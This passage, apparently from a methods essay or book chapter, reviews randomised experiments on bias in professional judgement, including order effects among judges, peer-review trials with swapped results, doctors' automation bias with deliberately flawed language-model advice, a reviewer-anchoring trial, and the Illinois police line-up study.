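When only the order of the evidence is randomised, the judge should end up equally confident of the suspect's guilt whichever piece came first. Researchers can therefore test for bias without knowing whether the suspect did it or how strong each piece of evidence is. They also don't have to invent misleading information, because everyone eventually sees the same file. But the order itself must not be informative. A lawyer who holds back a document until the end may have a reason, and a sensible judge could draw conclusions from that.

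*Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Poland with 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. The researchers summarised six real criminal cases and split each summary into an incriminating half and an exonerating half. Participants read some cases with the incriminating half first and others with the exonerating half first, then rated the suspect's guilt. For three of their six cases, they also rated guilt after reading the first half.

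Participants rated guilt higher when the incriminating half of the evidence came last. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors, 0.08 for attorneys and 0.21 for people without legal training. The effect of order did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.073), but with only 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of legal training.

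The second half of the evidence counted for more, the opposite of what anchoring on a first impression would have produced. Giving an early rating also seems to have pushed people further from that judgement once they read the opposing evidence. Participants who rated the suspect after reading the incriminating half gave a *lower* final rating of guilt, on average, than those who had only read it. When the exonerating half came first, those who rated early gave a higher final rating, on average. Wojciechowski and colleagues had predicted this from a model that borrows the probability rules of quantum mechanics, in which answering a question changes the state of mind a person brings to the next one.

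Rachlinski and Wistrich did find anchoring when they changed the order of whole cases. Judges who had just sentenced a minor offender to several months in prison gave a more serious offender a far shorter sentence than judges who took the cases in the opposite order. A prison term is a number that can carry over to the next case. The two halves of the Polish files instead contradicted each other, and the contrast may have made the second half more striking.

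An order effect shows that judgements are wrong in at least one of the two orders, but not which one. The effect may also depend on how the information is presented. Wojciechowski and colleagues mention an experiment in which family doctors gave more weight to later information. They also mention that another team re-examined this with a different presentation and found no order effect.

The Polish study used real cases and real judges, but working files rarely divide into an incriminating half and an exonerating half. Participants read printed booklets wherever they liked and returned them after about two weeks, so nobody could check that they read the halves in the right order. Flipping back and forth would probably have weakened the effect rather than created it, and psychology students who read the same material under supervision also showed the effect. Concern about how participants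 were chosen is harder to dismiss, because the first author recruited the professionals through his own network.

Wojciechowski and colleagues hoped to have the same person judge a case in both orders, so that differences between people would not affect the comparison. They gave the students the cases again three weeks later with the names changed, but many recognised the cases. Realistic cases are memorable, so researchers will usually have to show each order to different people.

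### The same work with one feature changed

Researchers can also send two groups of reviewers the same manuscript with different results. The groups may reasonably disagree about whether to publish it, because results are part of a paper's value, but they have much less reason to disagree about the methods section, which is identical.

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) approached 75 reviewers from the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists often used rewards to change how people act, and critics argued that a child rewarded for solving puzzles might lose interest once the rewards stopped. Mahoney wrote up an invented experiment on this question and swapped the labels on two curves, so that rewards appeared to increase the children's interest in one version and reduce it in another. A third version left out the results. The last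 two versions had ambiguous results, with a discussion that favoured the behaviourists in one and their critics in the other.

He received 67 reviews. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 6, for the first three versions.

| Reviewers' opinion of... | Results support behaviourism | Results contradict it | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
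| Whether to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The reviewers agreed that the topic was relevant, but thought much less of the methods when the results went against behaviourism.

Mahoney also got a measure he had not planned. Because of a typing error, the manuscript had eight children split evenly into three groups, which is impossible, and its results covered twelve. Only 25% of reviewers who saw supportive results pointed this out, compared with 71.4% of those who saw unwelcome ones. (Boudreau gives the first figure as 31% and says that Mahoney planted the contradiction, but Mahoney's own article has 25% and calls it an overlooked error.)

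These percentages represent 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14. If one more reviewer of the supportive version had mentioned the mistake, the p-value would have risen from just under 0.05 to about 0.11. The difference was also reversed in the two ambiguous versions, where 7 of 13 reviewers noticed the mistake when the discussion favoured behaviourism and 4 of 14 when it did not.

Boudreau objects that, with such small groups, a few unusually harsh or expert reviewers could account for the differences in the scores. Reviewers of the same version had predicted that their agreement about the methodology would be 0.69, where 1 is perfect, but it was only 0.03. Boudreau adds that the reviewers probably held different beliefs about rewards, so some may have found the opposite result more appealing.

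The significance tests already allow for an unlucky draw of reviewers, so the first objection does not invalidate the study, but it does leave the size of the effect almost unknown. Based on the published test for methodology, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.8-point difference runs from barely above zero to about 3.5 points. Boudreau treats the study as a precursor to better trials rather than a precise estimate, which seems right.

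Emerson and colleagues (2010) ran a much larger trial with only two versions. They sent an invented manuscript to reviewers for two orthopaedic journals and received 210 reviews, about 100 per version. The manuscript described a trial of whether surgical patients given antibiotics before an operation should also have them for 24 hours afterwards. In one version a treatment did better, and in the other there was no difference. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the team chose a question on which either answer would matter equally to patient care. This makes the benchmark more convincing even for the decision to publish, because surgeons would learn something useful from either version.

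Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97.3% of the time and the no-difference version 80.0% of the time. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although it was identical in both. Each version contained the same number of planted errors, five, and reviewers reported an average of 0.41 of them in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. All three differences were statistically significant. The gap in recommendations came mainly from one journal, where the rates were 98% and 71%. At the other journal they were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

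The reviewers had no obvious theory to defend, so this looks like a preference for positive findings rather than for findings that confirm the reviewer's beliefs, as in Mahoney's study. Mahoney's reviewers could have argued that a result contradicting a well-supported theory is more likely to come from a faulty experiment, so checking it more carefully can be sensible. That defence is weaker when doctors are still debating the question and neither answer should surprise them.

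The error counts are harder to interpret than they look. Boudreau points out, about a different study with planted errors, that a review includes only what the reviewer chose to report, which may not be everything the reviewer noticed. A reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper has more reason to list its faults, so the bias might lie in the decision and not in the reading. A no-difference paper would receive harsher criticism in either case.

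These trials come very close to real reviewing. Emerson's reviewers knew that a test manuscript might arrive at some point in the year and could opt out, but nobody told them which one it was. Of the 57 reviewers who answered Mahoney's follow-up questionnaire, only four had been suspicious. However, researchers must write an entire paper that experts will believe with either set of results, and the trial's finding may hold only for that paper. They must also change the feature without changing anything else. Science News mentions a Scandinavian study whose reviewers preferred a paper in English to the same paper in their own language and missed more errors in the English version. Swapping the labels on two curves does not change the prose, but a translation can easily be clearer or clumsier than the original.

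### Advice known to be wrong

When researchers know the correct answer to a case, they can give evaluators wrong advice and see who follows it. They cannot do this with most real advice. For instance, when courts show judges a risk score for a defendant, they usually cannot say what the right decision would have been.

Giving evaluators wrong advice from a computer is a good way to test for automation bias, which means accepting a machine's recommendation when the evidence at hand should have led them to reject it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences has led two trials of this with doctors who had training in AI. The AEA RCT Registry entry for the first, *Trust or Verify?*, describes a plan to study how doctors use diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. The doctors diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult error-free advice, and the other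 could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors with the flawed advice made less accurate diagnoses, even though they were free to ignore it.

According to MedPath, the scoring rule gave 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and 0 for a wrong one, and converted the total to a percentage. Only three of the six cases contained an error, so an average over all six understates the harm in those three. If wrong advice lowered doctors' scores by 20 percentage points on the flawed cases and had no effect on the others, their overall score would fall by only 10 points.

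The comparison with error-free advice is also hard to interpret. Suppose doctors would score 70% on a case with no advice, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The two advice groups would differ by 25 points, but wrong advice would have lowered doctors' scores by only 10 points compared with no advice. The other 15 points are the benefit of correct advice, which the wrong-advice group did not receive. A third group without any advice would separate these effects. It would also show whether each case contained enough evidence for a doctor to reach the right diagnosis, and so whether doctors should have been able to reject the wrong advice.

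Even a doctor who is worse off with the advice is not necessarily biased. Imagine a case with two possible diagnoses, a doctor who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree in two situations:

- The model is right and the doctor is wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
- The doctor is right and the model is wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

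The model is therefore right in 0.27/0.34, or 79%, of their disagreements. A doctor who knows nothing else about the case should defer to it, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. If the model is right only half the time, as it was for the group with planted errors, the figure drops to 30%, and the doctor should usually stick to her own diagnosis. But doctors who are used to a reliable model cannot know that the researchers have made it much less accurate.

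These trials are less realistic than ordinary practice mainly because researchers plant many errors in the model's advice, so that they have enough to study. This makes the doctors' usual level of trust inappropriate. Researchers can get around this problem because automation bias is defined in relation to the evidence at hand. If a blood test in the file flatly contradicts the advice, the doctor should reject the advice however reliable the model generally is. Errors that the file contradicts therefore make the best treatments. They have to appear in written cases, since no hospital could let researchers mislead doctors about real patients.

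The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), varied what doctors knew about the advice. It randomised 72 doctors, who again judged six written cases. According to Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, all the doctors received recommendations from a language model, and one group also received a nudge, a prompt meant to steer behaviour without restricting choices. The nudge combined information about the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

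This information makes the benchmark clearer, because a doctor who knows how accurate the model is can judge much better how much weight to give it. The researchers' stated aim is for doctors to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. Measuring that requires both good and bad advice, because a nudge that made doctors distrust everything would help them on the flawed cases and hurt them on the sound ones. The nudge also has two parts, so comparing doctors with and without it cannot show which part made the difference. If the colours work simply by telling doctors when to ignore the model's advice, which is possible, the doctors would still be following a machine.

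Trials with planted errors also cannot establish that doctors trust machines too much in general. The radiologists in the earlier study gave AI predictions too little weight on average, but they could still have wrongly followed some bad ones. A trial that includes only bad predictions would not measure how often they ignored good advice.

| What researchers vary | Unbiased response | Main cost in realism | Example of a result |
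|---|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary number | No change | Professionals seldom meet such numbers or compare a case with them | Median fine of $1,683 with the high address and $1,000 with the low one (The Volokh Conspiracy) |
| The order of the evidence | The same final judgement in either order | Real files rarely split into two opposing halves | Judges' ratings of guilt 0.14 higher when incriminating evidence came last (Wojciechowski and colleagues) |
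| One feature of the work | The same opinion of everything else | Researchers must invent work that is believable in both versions | 0.41 errors reported with positive results and 0.85 with no difference (Emerson and colleagues) |
| Whether the advice is correct | Rejecting advice that the evidence contradicts | Errors are unusually common, and the cases are written ones | Less accurate diagnoses with flawed advice (first trial led by Qazi) |

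## Ruling out other explanations

Random assignment does not ensure that a treatment changes only what the researchers intended. Reviewers who find a planted error learn both that the paper has a flaw and that its authors were careless. If they give it a low score, a randomised trial will show that the error lowered the score, but not whether the flaw or the carelessness mattered. The reviewer-anchoring trial by Liu and colleagues shows how much work it takes to remove such unintended differences.

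### Why real rebuttals are hard to interpret

At computer science conferences, authors can respond to their reviews in a rebuttal, and reviewers may then revise their scores. Authors often complain that reviewers hardly change them. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores before and after rebuttal at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025.

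Anchoring on the first score could explain this, but so could weak rebuttals or reviewers who never read them. Where scores did change, some reviewers may have been responding to each other and not to the authors. A reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores were the strongest predictors of a change, and disagreement between reviewers fell by 9–10%. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate these causes without a control group of reviewers who had not seen the other reviews. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) adds that the public scores cannot show how often a rebuttal corrected a mistaken review or improved the paper.

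The obvious experiment has similar problems. Researchers could give some reviewers a weak version of a paper, send each of them a rebuttal that answers their criticisms, and compare their revised scores with those of reviewers who saw only a strong version. Liu and colleagues point out that anchoring would be only one possible reason for lower revised scores. The rebuttals might have been unconvincing, or the reviewers might have penalised the authors for their initial mistakes. Even with a rebuttal, the weak paper might still be worse than the strong one. And if the experiment drew attention to the rebuttal, reviewers might guess what was being tested and behave differently.

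### The figure that seemed to be broken

Liu and colleagues recruited 108 researchers from nine US universities and randomly assigned 54 to each group. All had or were studying for a PhD in computer science or a related field, and all had published in the last five years. Each joined a half-hour video call with an experimenter and reviewed the same invented paper on a web page, as if for a large AI conference.

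The paper's main result was in an animated figure. In the control group it worked, and showed a rating rising from 2.21 to 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the experimental group it had frozen on the first frame, where the rating reached only 2.23. For this group, the session went as follows:

1. The participant read the paper with the frozen figure and scored it overall and in five categories, with a sentence to justify each category score.
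2. The review form asked for comments on the animated figures, or "N/A" from anyone who had not seen any. The participant wrote "N/A".
3. The experimenter claimed to be looking over the review, and meanwhile swapped the working figure into the web page.
4. The experimenter acted confused by the "N/A", said there should have been an animation, and asked the participant to reload the page.
5. The participant saw the working figure, and the experimenter invited them to edit any part of their review.

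The control group scored the paper once, and its scores are the benchmark.

Nearly every odd feature of this procedure rules out another explanation. Liu and colleagues corrected a number rather than arguing for the paper's importance, because a reviewer can reasonably be unpersuaded by such an argument. They made the improvement about twenty times larger in the working figure and chose a practical topic with simple measures, so that any computer scientist could see the difference. Unlike a standard rebuttal, the correction mattered whatever the reviewer had criticised.

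The "technical error" rules out another explanation for low scores, because reviewers had no reason to blame the authors for a frozen web page. Otherwise, reviewers who think that authors should have got their results right the first time might deliberately leave a score low, which would look exactly like anchoring.

Both groups also ended up with the same paper. Rebuttals written for each reviewer would have left reviewers with slightly different final evidence, which no single control group could match. Here only the figure changed. Liu and colleagues kept the surrounding text vague and gave the main result only in the figure, so that neither version would contradict the text.

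To keep participants from guessing the purpose, the experimenters told them that the study was about how new media, such as animations, affect reviews. This cover story gave the experimenters a reason to ask about animated figures, and the answer "N/A" gave them an excuse to reload the page. They practised the deception in fourteen pilot sessions, as it was hard to maintain. Some participants took the frozen figure for the animated one and commented on it, so the experimenter had to draw them out until the misunderstanding became clear. Others asked whether they should be seeing an animation. The experimenter pretended not to know which version they had, because saying "yes" would have revealed the error too soon and saying "no" would have contradicted what came next.

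At the end, the experimenter asked participants whether they had suspected deception and, if so, what they thought the study was really about. Liu and colleagues planned to exclude anyone who mentioned re-reviewing or rebuttals, and nobody did. This is reassuring, although the rule would have missed people who suspected something but couldn't say what.

### Whether the treatment worked

A manipulation check tests whether the treatment changed what the researchers meant it to change. In this trial, the frozen figure had to make reviewers think less of the paper. Otherwise they would have had no low first opinion to anchor them, and their final scores would have matched the control group's even if they were highly prone to anchoring.

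Liu and colleagues compared the experimental and control groups before and after the correction. They measured the difference as the probability that a randomly chosen control reviewer gave a higher score than a randomly chosen experimental reviewer, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tended to score higher.

| Score | Experimental average | Control average | Probability that the control score is higher (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
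|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10), before correction | 5.52 | 6.04 | 0.59 (0.48 to 0.69) | 0.058 |
| Evaluation of evidence (1–4), before correction | 1.91 | 2.35 | 0.64 (0.54 to 0.73) | 0.010 |
| Overall, after correction | 5.91 | 6.04 | 0.50 (0.40 to 0.61) | 0.61 |
| Evaluation of evidence, after correction | 2.39 | 2.35 | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.59) | 0.61 |

The first two rows show the manipulation check. The frozen figure clearly lowered the evidence score, its direct target, but its effect on the overall score was less certain, so the evidence score is the better test of anchoring. The last two rows show the results of that test. There is no sign of anchoring, but the confidence intervals are too wide to rule it out.

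The individual changes show why the ICLR percentages are poor evidence of anchoring. In the experimental group, 39 of the 54 reviewers (72%) left their overall score unchanged, much as real reviewers do. Nine raised it by one point and six by two, for a total of 21 points, or 0.39 per reviewer. The group's initial scores were only 0.52 below the control group's on average, so these fifteen people closed three quarters of the gap. Most reviewers can keep their scores without leaving the group's average much too low, because the right correction for many of them is less than one point on the scale.

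The figure should not have affected reviewers' scores for novelty or clarity. Only one reviewer changed their novelty score and none changed their clarity score, while 22 changed their score for the evidence. If reloading the page had put reviewers in a more generous mood, they might have raised all their scores, so the treatment seems to have been as narrow as Liu and colleagues intended.

The experiment was harder to interpret than the researchers had hoped. Altogether, 31 reviewers changed their comments on the evidence, so at least nine responded to the new figure in their comments without changing their scores. Some participants said that the paper gave too little context to tell whether even the larger improvement was impressive. Asking reviewers what the figure showed, and then how good the result was, would have separated those who missed the change from those who saw it but were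 unimpressed.

### Explanations the trial leaves open

There could have been some anchoring despite the result of no difference, if another effect raised scores in the experimental group. The experimenter pointed out to this group that the figure had been wrong and asked for an edited review, which may have nudged people to raise their scores. A rise to 2.63 may also look more impressive to someone who has just seen 2.23.

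People who answer the same question twice may want to appear consistent, which would have made anchoring look stronger than it was. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of attitudes to automated nuclear weapons, considers this problem and cites Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), who found that asking the same people twice gave much the same results as asking different people. This finding is encouraging, but it comes from surveys, and a reviewer has more invested in a written judgement than a respondent has in a survey answer.

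A third group could help show whether a weak first impression or committing to an early score lowers the final scores. Its members would see the frozen figure and then the working one, but give scores only at the end. If they scored lower than the control group, the first impression would be responsible. If they matched the control group while reviewers who had scored twice gave lower final scores, the cause would be the early commitment.

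Liu and colleagues deliberately left out the social side of reviewing. At a real conference, the other reviewers and the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, can see a reviewer's first score. A reviewer may defend that score to avoid looking careless, even after privately changing her mind. This would be just as bad for the paper's authors as anchoring, but it would not be anchoring in the usual sense. Including other reviewers in the experiment would also have exposed participants to each other's scores, which could have changed theirs for a different reason. To test for face-saving alone, researchers could hide all other scores from each reviewer and tell a randomly chosen half that other reviewers will see both their first and revised scores.

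### Participants who guess the purpose

Liu and colleagues took great care to prevent a demand effect, which is a change in behaviour caused by participants guessing what the experiment is about. Such effects may not usually be large. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effect sizes from 52 studies in which researchers gave participants explicit cues about what to expect. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by a Hedges' g of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), though the effect varied between studies. This is about a quarter of the average anchoring effect of 0.825. A demand effect of that size could explain a small anchoring result but not a typical one.

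*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) found even less. It told a randomly chosen share of its 2,254 participants the hypothesis of the study they were in. Their beliefs about the hypothesis shifted, which showed that they had understood it, but their behaviour, judgements and attitudes did not change. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of research in economics, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

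We can conclude little from this about professionals at work. *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings* found only seven relevant studies, one of which was an experiment. Professionals may also react differently from online volunteers, who have little reason to mind if a study finds them biased. A judge who realises that the number in "Roadhouse 11,866" is a test will probably try to ignore it, because judges are supposed to be impartial. A reviewer who guesses that an experiment is about stubbornness will probably revise more generously. In both cases the demand effect would hide a bias. A cover story is therefore especially important for a trial that finds no effect, such as Liu and colleagues'.

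Many researchers ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, then compare those who guessed correctly with the rest. This is worth doing but can mislead, because the two groups were not randomly assigned. People who see through a cover story may be more attentive, and attentive people may be less biased anyway. It is better to choose at random which participants to inform, as Bornmann and Ganser did when they warned some raters that a code would serve as an anchor.

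Researchers can also use explicit hints to put bounds on a demand effect. Suppose a high anchor raises scores by 1.0 point when reviewers hear nothing about the hypothesis. The researchers then tell a second group that they expect a large effect and a third that they expect a small one, and the anchor raises scores by 1.2 and 0.7 points respectively. If any hints in the ordinary version are weaker than these explicit statements, the effect without any hints should lie between 0.7 and 1.2 points. If the range included zero, a demand effect alone could explain the result.

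### Anchoring or confirmation bias?

Even when a trial has no confounders, researchers may mislabel the bias it finds. Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues found that doctors' diagnoses shifted when the patient in a written case suggested a serious illness, and they called this anchoring. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) accept the finding but think it could equally be confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured idea and discount evidence against it.

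On their account, anchoring affects how much weight a doctor gives the first piece of information, while confirmation bias affects how she handles what comes later. A small calculation shows why the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that the patient's suggestion is worthless as evidence and that a doctor should give the illness even odds. A test result then arrives that is four times as likely in patients without the illness. By Bayes' rule,

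new odds = old odds × (probability of the result with the illness / probability of the result without it),

so an unbiased doctor moves from odds of 1 to odds of 1/4, which is a probability of 20%. An anchored doctor might start from odds of 3 because of the patient's suggestion but read the test correctly, and end up with odds of 3/4. A doctor with confirmation bias might start from even odds but partly explain the result away, treating the ratio as 3/4 when it is really 1/4. She ends up with odds of 3/4 as well.

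| Probability of the illness | Before any test | After one negative test | After a second negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased doctor | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Anchored doctor | 75% | 43% | 16% |
| Doctor with confirmation bias | 50% | 43% | 36% |

Researchers who ask for an opinion only after the first test cannot tell the last two doctors apart. They could do so by asking before the test or by adding a second one. Martínez and Martínez make this criticism of the Spanish experiment, which did not record what doctors suspected before they heard the patient's suggestion.

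Anchored doctors may also adjust too little when later evidence arrives. If so, they should underreact to evidence both for and against their initial judgement, while doctors with confirmation bias should resist only evidence against it. Researchers could test this by giving some doctors a supportive test result and others a contrary one, then checking whether both groups adjust too little.

Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment that independently varies the type of cue doctors receive and whether they write down their own hypotheses before or after receiving it. The cue is either neutral, such as "you are the 47th patient today", or relevant, such as a diagnosis suggested by the patient. They also recommend a control group with no cue.

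The design has two weaknesses. First, the number 47 might influence an estimate of the patient's age or of the probability of an illness, but it cannot steer a doctor towards pneumonia. Even if this neutral cue had no effect on the diagnosis, a suggested diagnosis could still act as an anchor. Second, asking doctors for their hypotheses first is itself an intervention, since they may then stick to what they wrote, or overreact against it as the Polish judges seemed to do after rating a suspect early. It would be safer to stop a randomly chosen group right after the suggestion, ask what they think, and compare their answers with those of a group that heard no suggestion.

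Martínez and Martínez also recommend recording the steps that lead to a diagnosis, such as which tests doctors order and what information they request. They take it as direct evidence of confirmation bias if doctors mostly order tests that could support the suggested illness and neglect tests for the alternatives. In Ly and colleagues' study, the emergency doctors who had read "heart failure" showed this pattern. But the pattern is weaker evidence than Martínez and Martínez suggest, because a doctor who initially overestimates the probability of heart failure, and reasons correctly from there, would order the same tests. Test orders can reveal confirmation bias only among doctors who start with similar beliefs.

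The distinction between anchoring and confirmation bias matters most for choosing a remedy. Martínez and Martínez suggest that other reference points or a pause before the final decision may be enough against anchoring, whereas confirmation bias calls for more demanding methods, such as looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The distinction matters less to an editor who only wants to know whether reviewers revise their scores enough. Reviewers who dismissed the working figure because they already disliked the paper would also have ended with lower scores than the control group, so Liu and colleagues' result counts equally against both biases.

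### Two changes at once: the Illinois line-ups

Confounding can be much cruder than this, even in a large, government-backed study. In a police line-up, a witness looks at a suspect among several "fillers", who are known to be innocent. Traditionally, the witness sees everyone at once, and the officer running the line-up knows who the suspect is. Psychologists had found in laboratory experiments that witnesses made fewer mistakes when they saw people one at a time. They also recommended blind administration, in which the officer does not know who the suspect is.

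In 2003, the Illinois legislature told the state police to test these reforms for a year. Their 2006 report shocked reformers. Witnesses picked an innocent person in 9% of the new line-ups and only 3% of the traditional ones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In police lineups, is the method the suspect?*

Every new line-up was both one-at-a-time and blind, while every traditional line-up was neither. The difference of 6 points is therefore the combined effect of two changes, and this comparison can't separate them. Showing people one at a time might have added all 6 points and blinding none. Or blinding might have added 10 points while showing people one at a time removed 4, in which case the laboratory experiments were right.

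The second possibility is plausible. In *Police Lineups*, Schuster describes a witness who names a filler and hears the officer reply, "Make sure you look at all the photos." A witness who takes the hint will drop the filler and might choose the suspect instead. The traditional line-up would then produce fewer visible mistakes even though witnesses remembered no better, and if the suspect was innocent, a harmless mistake would have become a serious one.

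Schacter, Dawes and colleagues argued in *Studying Eyewitness Investigations in the Field* that the confound severely limited what the study could show about real police work. Schuster quotes their panel of seven, which included Kahneman, as saying that the design "guaranteed that most outcomes would be difficult or impossible to interpret". The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, reported in 2012 that some defenders cited earlier research that had found no difference between blind and non-blind administration. If that was also true in Illinois, showing people one at a time would account for the whole difference. But the study could not test this, and it was meant to replace assumptions carried over from other research.

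Comparing the two packages is not enough, even if police departments would adopt both reforms together. That is often a good reason to test a package, but here an officer who knows who the suspect is affects the measurement as well as the witness. According to the National Institute of Justice, critics noted that officers had failed to record some of the filler choices in traditional line-ups.

The police also had not assigned cases at random, so the study was not really a randomised trial. Critics said that harder cases tended to go to the new procedure. Steblay (2011), in *What We Know Now*, examined 100 reports from one of the three Illinois cities, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Witnesses in the traditional line-ups were more likely to know the offender already or to have picked out the suspect before, and less time had passed since the crime. Record-keeping also differed,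 with reports quoting the witness's own words for 83% of the new line-ups and 39% of the traditional ones.

The American Judicature Society later ran a field experiment with four police departments that avoided these problems. Computers ran the line-ups and assigned the method at random, and the analysis included only the 497 blind line-ups. Witnesses chose a filler in 18.1% of line-ups that showed everyone at once and in 12.2% of those that showed people one at a time, while they chose the suspect about equally often (25.5% and 27.3%). The National Institute of Justice calls the difference in filler choices statistically significant, but the result is borderline. If the groups were about equal in size, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly zero to 12 percentage points.

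The table puts the two studies together, with the share of line-ups in which a witness chose an innocent filler.

| | Officer knows the suspect | Officer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 3% (Illinois) | 18.1% (later experiment) |
| One at a time | Not tested | 9% (Illinois), 12.2% (later experiment) |

In line-ups that showed everyone at once, witnesses chose fillers six times as often when the officer did not know who the suspect was. The cities and cases also differed, so blinding may not explain the whole gap. Still, it seems more likely that officers in Illinois steered witnesses or left out some of their mistakes than that witnesses there were so much better at avoiding fillers. To measure the effects of blinding and presentation, and whether one depends on the other, a single experiment would have to randomly assign line-ups to all four combinations of blind or non-blind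 officer and simultaneous or one-at-a-time presentation.

Researchers still disagree about which way of showing suspects is better. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* cites a large field study that found little difference between them when police followed other good practices. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, defend the results of a 2016 study in Houston that favoured showing everyone at once.

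In trials of professional judgement, an experimenter who knows each participant's group can influence the results, just as an officer who knows which person is the suspect can influence a witness in a traditional line-up. Liu and colleagues' experimenter knew the groups and spoke to participants throughout, so a warmer tone when asking for revisions could have raised the scores. The researchers tried to prevent this by answering questions identically in both groups. A web page that automatically displayed a standard message about its "error" would have been safer.

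### A checklist of confounders

Researchers can detect most confounders, but only if they collect the right data. Before the trial, they need to plan to record reasons as well as scores, include some outcomes that the treatment should not affect, and log what staff said and did. In a small trial, finding no sign of a confounder is weak evidence that it is absent.

| Possible confounder | How it would show in the data |
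|---|---|
| The treatment was too weak or went unnoticed | First scores match the control group's, and participants cannot say what they saw |
| The correction was unconvincing | Written reasons dispute the correction, and scores lag mainly among the people who dispute it |
| Evaluators penalised the author | Scores stay low even for qualities the mistake did not affect, and recover when the mistake is clearly someone else's fault |
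| The final evidence was unequal | New evaluators who see only the two final versions, side by side or in separate groups, rate them differently |
| Participants guessed the purpose | The effect changes when researchers randomly reveal the hypothesis |
| Evaluators wanted to look consistent | Scores lag among people who gave a first score, but not among people who saw the same material and scored only once |
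| Evaluators defended themselves in front of colleagues | Scores lag more when colleagues can see them, and private opinions differ from public scores |
| The treatment changed two things at once | The effect shrinks or disappears when researchers vary one of them and hold the other fixed |
| Staff knew who was in which group | Notes are fuller, prompts more frequent or errors less often recorded in one group |
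| Assignment was not really random | Groups differ in traits measured before the treatment by more than chance would explain |
| People dropped out because of the treatment | Completion rates differ, or those who remain in each group had different traits at the start |

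## Running the trial in a working institution or a simulation

Liu and colleagues could swap a figure halfway through a review because they had invented the paper, so no real author was waiting for a decision. They ran a vignette study, in which evaluators judge invented or reconstructed cases with no real consequences. The alternative is a field experiment, a randomised trial conducted on real decisions in a working institution. Researchers then learn how evaluators behave when their decisions have consequences, but lose much of their control over what evaluators see and whether they pay attention to it.

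### What changes when the decision is real

A reviewer for a real journal knows that her score may get a paper rejected. She fits the review in between teaching and her own research, the editor knows her name, and other reviewers may read what she writes. It is hard to predict whether these conditions make her more or less biased. Fear of rejecting a good paper may make her more careful, while a heavy workload probably makes anchoring worse, as mental load does in laboratory experiments. An editor who rates her reviews may prompt her to check the evidence again, or to defend her first score so as not to look careless. Colleagues can correct her mistakes, but they can also persuade her to adopt their mistaken views. So researchers cannot predict the effect at a journal by reducing the effect found in a vignette study by some standard amount.

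Real cases also contain more information than invented ones, which makes an anchor easier to overlook. An invented case often fits on one page, where the anchor may be one of ten facts, while a real manuscript may have thirty pages and appendices.

A simulation gives researchers more control. All 108 reviewers in Liu and colleagues' trial judged the same paper, whereas a real paper usually has two to four reviewers, and real papers vary greatly in quality. Reviewers at a journal can also ignore requests, skip emails and drop out. Researchers can rarely give them false information about a real case, because it might harm someone.

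The institution also has to agree to the trial. *The present and future of peer review* lists obstacles to randomised trials at journals. Consent is hard to get, the journals that take part may not be typical, and some scientific circles are unfriendly to audits. People may also behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, which would remove much of the benefit of studying real decisions.

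### What journals and funders have allowed

Even so, quite a few institutions have agreed to take part. Boudreau surveys 52 published studies of peer review up to the end of 2025 (the accompanying table lists 54). Most tested something on the real work of journals, conferences or funders, but a few, including Liu and colleagues' trial, used reconstructed evaluations. Editors have let researchers hide authors' names, train reviewers, pay them, shorten their deadlines and send them fake manuscripts.

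Boudreau concludes that such interventions often change what reviewers do but have little effect on their core judgements. Three of the trials illustrate the pattern:

| Journal and intervention | Change in behaviour | Change in judgement |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Public Economics*: a deadline of four weeks instead of six | Median time to review fell from 47.8 to 35.5 days, or to 27.2 days with a $100 reward as well | No measurable change in recommendations |
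| *Critical Care Medicine*: $250 for a completed review | 49.8% of invitations led to a review, compared with 42.2% | Not tested directly, but editors rated the reviews about equally good |
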